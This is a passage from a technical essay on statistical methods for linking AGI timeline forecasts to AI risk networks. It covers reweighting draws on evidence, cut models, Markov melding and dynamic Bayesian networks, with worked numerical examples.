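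In Judea Pearl's notation for causal models, the first column is P(catastrophe | T = t) and the second is P(catastrophe | do(T = t)). With a file of draws, the modeller estimates the first, where the date is observed, by keeping only the rows with that date, and the second, where the date is caused, by keeping every row and overwriting its date. Overwriting gives the right answer here because we assumed that the spending doesn't affect takeoff. Waiting periods and pauses do affect it, so the modeller has to go back to the source model or an emulator for those.

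### Updating the draws when evidence arrives

Suppose a signal arrives that is four times as likely if AGI is easy, such as an unexpectedly cheap training success. The chance that AGI is easy rises from 50% to 80%. The modeller can update a file of draws by giving each easy row a weight of 1.6 and each hard row a weight of 0.4. Every row keeps its own takeoff, so the risk becomes

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 3.1% = 40.6%.

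If the modeller updates only the arrival date, the chance that safety methods aren't ready rises from 44.2% to 60.1%. The chance that people can't correct errors during takeoff stays at 44.2%, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 26.6%. The correct risk before the signal was also 26.6%, so a modeller who started with that figure would conclude that the signal made no difference.

If evidence has no bearing on takeoff, the modeller can update the date alone. For example, a company might bring AGI forward by buying chips that it will have used up before takeoff begins. The modeller therefore needs to know why a forecast moved, which a new median date doesn't show.

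A new run is better than reweighting when strong evidence leaves most of the weight on a few rows, as the AI Futures Project's November filter did, or when the analysis needs a kind of future that the source model never simulated. New runs may be needed often, since the AI Futures Project said in its spring update that it tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter.

A modeller can also count the same evidence twice. If forecasters have already raised the probability of "easy" to 80% because of the signal, and the modeller then enters the signal as an observation in the risk network, that probability rises to 94% and the risk to 47.2%. Recording the forecast's date and the evidence behind it helps prevent this.

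### Should the risk network revise the timeline?

Evidence inside the risk network can also change the estimated arrival date, as news about safety methods did in the three-node example. Whether a modeller should allow this depends on how much they trust the risk network's conditional probabilities.

Let h be the difficulty of AGI, Z the evidence used in the timeline model, Y the evidence in the risk network, and θ the network's other unknowns. Full Bayesian updating gives

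p(h | Z, Y) × p(θ | h, Y).

Suppose the modeller thinks a serious AI accident in the next two years has a 30% chance if AGI is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. If an accident happens, the chance that AGI is easy rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk rises to 38.3%. Full updating uses all the modeller's beliefs consistently, which is a strong argument for it if the 30% and 10% are well founded. If they are guesses, full updating lets a weak part of the risk network change a forecast that other people built from measured trends.

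A cut model blocks this backward flow. It uses

p(h | Z) × p(θ | h, Y),

which differs from full updating only in the first factor. The accident can still change what the modeller believes about θ, such as how careful companies are, but the chance that AGI is easy stays at 50%. With a file of draws, the modeller updates the rest of the network separately for each row and leaves the rows' weights alone.

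Martyn Plummer's *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (2015) uses an example from epidemiology. Surveys measured how common human papillomavirus was in several populations, and a second model related infection to rates of cervical cancer. Under full updating, the cancer data would also change the infection estimates, partly to make up for flaws in the second model. A cut prevents the cancer data from affecting those estimates. Plummer also showed that a popular shortcut for computing cuts can give answers that depend on the details of the sampling program. More reliable methods refit the second model for each imported value, which takes longer.

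A cut ignores real information. For example, an accident may well be evidence that AI is advancing faster than forecasters thought. In that case, the modeller could report the accident to the timeline forecasters, who can decide what it implies.

Full updating and cuts both take the probability of h from the timeline model. But the risk network may already contain its own, perhaps because its experts judged AGI to be easy with a probability of 30% when they answered other questions. Markov melding, introduced by Goudie and colleagues in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2019), joins two models that each have a distribution for a shared quantity. It removes both distributions and puts a pooled one in their place:

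p(h, a, b) = p_pool(h) × p₁(a | h) × p₂(b | h).

Here a and b stand for everything else in the two models, including their evidence. Averaging 50% and 30% with equal weights gives 40%, and updating on the accident then raises this to 67%.

| Method | Chance that AGI is easy after the accident | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full updating from the timeline forecast | 75% | 38.3% |
| Cut | 50% | 26.6% |
| Melding with equal weights | 67% | 34.4% |

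Melding makes sense when both models contain worthwhile information about the shared quantity and the modeller doesn't want to rebuild them as one. Goudie and colleagues used it to combine evidence about the severity of influenza. The modeller has to choose the pooling weights and work out the prior distribution for h that each model implies, which is difficult if several quantities are shared. Melding also assumes that the two bodies of evidence don't overlap. This assumption could easily fail if both models draw on METR's findings about Anthropic.

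For most current AI risk networks, a cut is probably the safer default, because so many of their conditional probabilities are expert guesses. It also helps to run full updating and compare the results. The choice matters little if they are close, but if they differ as much as in the table, the modeller should check which conditional probabilities are moving the timeline before trusting either result.

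### When risk and timelines affect each other

A cut stops evidence in the risk network from flowing back to the timeline, but it can't represent a real effect in that direction, such as an accident that causes governments to slow AI down. Adding an arrow from accidents to arrival date wouldn't work in MTAIR's network either, because the arrow would create a loop and the network is acyclic.

A dynamic Bayesian network gets round this by having a separate copy of each variable for each period, with the loop's arrows pointing forward in time. Capability in 2027 affects accidents in 2027, which affect regulation in 2028, which affects capability in 2028. If Xₜ stands for all the variables in period t, then

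P(X₀, …, Xₙ) = P(X₀) × P(X₁ | X₀) × … × P(Xₙ | Xₙ₋₁).

Suppose AI needs three more years of active development. After each of the first two, there is a 25% chance of an accident that halts development for a year. AI then has a 56% chance of arriving in three years, a 38% chance of arriving in four and a 6% chance of arriving in five. Adding the average delay of half a year to the original date would give 3.5 years, which is not a possible arrival time in this example. It would also leave out the fact that AI arrives late only if there has been an accident, which matters if accidents lead people to prepare.

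The formula assumes that each period depends only on the one before, so the variables have to record everything from earlier periods that still matters. A network that tracks capability but leaves out unused algorithms and chips can't represent the catching up after a pause, so it treats every pause as a permanent delay. Adding variables soon makes the network hard to compute, because eight variables with five states each have 390,625 combinations in every period. The periods also have to be short, because takeoff lasts under a year in a tenth of the Full Takeoff Model's completed runs, and yearly periods wouldn't capture most of what happens during those takeoffs. Monthly periods over 30 years would require 360 copies of each variable.

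Alternatively, a modeller can keep the timeline model and the risk network as separate programs that exchange results every simulated month. In each draw, the timeline model advances by a month and passes its capability level to the risk network. The network samples whether an accident or a new regulation occurs and passes back any change in computing power or research staff, which the timeline model uses for the next month. This keeps the source model's equations and feedback intact, and the modeller doesn't have to reduce capability to five states.

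Running the timeline model and the risk network in step requires a timeline program that can be paused and given new inputs partway through, so a file of saved draws isn't enough. The modeller also has to rerun both models for every new policy rule. Updating on evidence is harder than in a Bayesian network, because the modeller has to simulate many histories and keep or reweight those that match the evidence. If 2% of histories include an accident like the one observed, only about 200 of 10,000 simulations will match. Running in step is most useful for comparing policies that react to events, such as a rule that halts training after an accident. If the policy is fixed and the risk network doesn't affect the timeline, rerunning the timeline model once and importing the new draws gives the same answer with much less work.
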